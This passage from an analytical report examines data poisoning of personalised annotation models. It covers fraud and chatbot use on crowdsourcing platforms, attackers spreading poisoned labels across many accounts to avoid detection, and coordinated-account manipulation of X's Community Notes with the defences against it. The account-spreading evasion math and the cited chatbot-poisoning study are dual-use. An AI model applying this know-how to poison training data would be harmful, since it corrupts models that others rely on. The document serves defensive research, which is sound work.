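Personalisation also doesn't help when everyone gets the same result, such as an average review score. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Even if a model predicted every rater's score perfectly, the stores would still have to decide how much the group's opinions should count. Deciding whether to remove a post raises the same problem. Chew and colleagues say their framework makes the tension between consensus and pluralism visible but does not resolve it.

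### How many annotators are malicious?

The damage in the second simulation became significant only when more than 30% of annotators were malicious. No study appears to have measured how common malicious annotators are. Recent studies measure careless, automated or fraudulent answers, which are usually motivated by money. The review *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* distinguishes people who rush through a survey from people who take it several times for extra pay or out of curiosity, but neither group is trying to corrupt the result.

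Measured rates of AI-assisted work are low on the better platforms. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the research platform Prolific with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, as sentiment annotation does. Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted work, so a worker's approval rate is a poor indicator of AI use. The true figure may be higher, because the study did not cover other chatbots.

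For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They found automated responses at rates of 11 to 16% on MTurk and at most 1% on the other platforms, but considered poor work by humans a bigger problem. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. A critic quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* objects that outsiders cannot check it.

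Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found the same contrast with a broader measure. In summer 2025, they ran a short survey about drones and looked for signs, such as pasted text, that a language model had helped with at least one written answer. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, but they surveyed only about 50 people on each platform and could not confirm their suspicions.

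Fraud is worst in surveys that anyone can join through a link. *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, cites estimates of 15 to 30% fraud across the market research industry. It also cites several studies that recruited through social media and judged about 95% of responses to be fake. The review warns that checks for fraud can also flag genuine people who make little effort. It mentions some respondents who want to disrupt research, including in a survey that paid nothing.

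Paid work on AI training data has similar problems. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran a project that supplied training data for Google's AI systems. Futurism reports, citing internal documents, that contributors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and chatbot text over 11 months in 2023 and 2024, and that many still got paid. This did harm, but the contributors' likely motive was quick money.

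Random answers from careless annotators add noise to a model's predictions, while trigger attackers all push them in one direction. Chatbot answers fall in between, because many people who paste them will submit similar labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers, of whom 44 had noticed text from language models in crowdsourced answers. About a third of those 44 had noticed close similarity between different workers' answers. A program that looks for collusion could flag such workers as a coordinated group.

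The clearest documented campaigns, against Gmail and the CNN app, took place where anyone could submit feedback and choose what to rate. The closest case among paid annotators comes from a study by Chuang and colleagues, who suspected sabotage by gaming company staff afraid of losing their jobs. None of this suggests that 30 to 50% of a paid annotation team would be malicious, but shares that high are quite possible for a single product or topic in an open feedback system.

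Successful attacks may be missing from the record because nobody noticed them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied a different setting, in which attackers contributed poisoned examples to a chatbot's training data to extract other people's contributions. The best filter for detecting those examples reached an F1 of only 0.378.

### One attacker with many accounts

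User-ID and HuBi-Medium learn about accounts, and one person can have several accounts. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of their MTurk participants had closely related IP addresses, which may indicate coordination or duplicate accounts. NORC cites a study in which respondents got around the screening questions and took the survey repeatedly under different identities.

In the first simulation, each of the 41 attackers supplied about 156 training labels. If each had spread these labels over 78 accounts, 99% of all IDs would have been malicious, although still only a quarter of the labels would have been poisoned. The damage to the shared model would have been the same, but User-ID would have had only two labels from each malicious account.

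Two labels are too few to recognise an attacker. If genuine annotators again label a quarter of the texts negative, attackers who poison half of their labels choose negative 62.5% of the time, which is 37.5 percentage points higher. With two labels, chance typically moves a genuine annotator's rate by about 31 points, so the groups overlap heavily. With ten labels, chance moves the rate by about 14 points, so the difference is usually visible. To avoid recognition, attackers would therefore need many accounts with very few labels each.

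Even then, genuine annotators with many labels would keep some protection. The poison would make the common prediction more negative, but the model could learn from a person's own 156 labels that they rate less negatively. People with only a few labels would be more exposed. So would everyone if the attack targeted particular keywords, because few people supply many labels for any one keyword. These are inferences, since no published experiment appears to have tested either model against attackers spread across accounts.

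The nearest test concerns Community Notes, the system with which users of the social network X add fact-checks to posts. Other users rate each note, and the system predicts the ratings with a formula similar to HuBi-Medium's:

```
rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n
```

Here `μ` is the general average, `i_u` is the rater's leniency and `i_n` is the note's helpfulness. The product is large when the rater's viewpoint, `f_u`, matches the note's, `f_n`. X decides which notes everyone sees mainly by `i_n`, which is high only if people who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful.

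In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. When about 12% of them consistently marked down helpful notes, no helpful note was published, even though these raters did not coordinate. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with the consensus, but at that level the bad raters had shifted the consensus.

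In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used X's real data to study coordinated accounts. A rater's viewpoint value comes entirely from their past ratings, so one person can build accounts that appear to hold opposing views and then have them agree. In simulations, fewer than ten such ratings could get up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores published. The researchers estimated that an account costs about $3 a month, but they tested only the core formula, without X's other safeguards. Still, HuBi-Medium's user vectors also come from each account's past labels, so an attacker could in principle shape them in the same way.

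Limiting each account's influence can make this problem worse. Bursztein recommends capping the number of training examples per user, but notes that rate limits encourage attackers to create more accounts. A cap also leaves a personalised model with fewer labels from which to learn about each person.

X chose a different defence, which several of the paper's authors helped to build as employees. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that the system requested, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose which notes the system asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if the system asked a random 1% of users to rate each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts.
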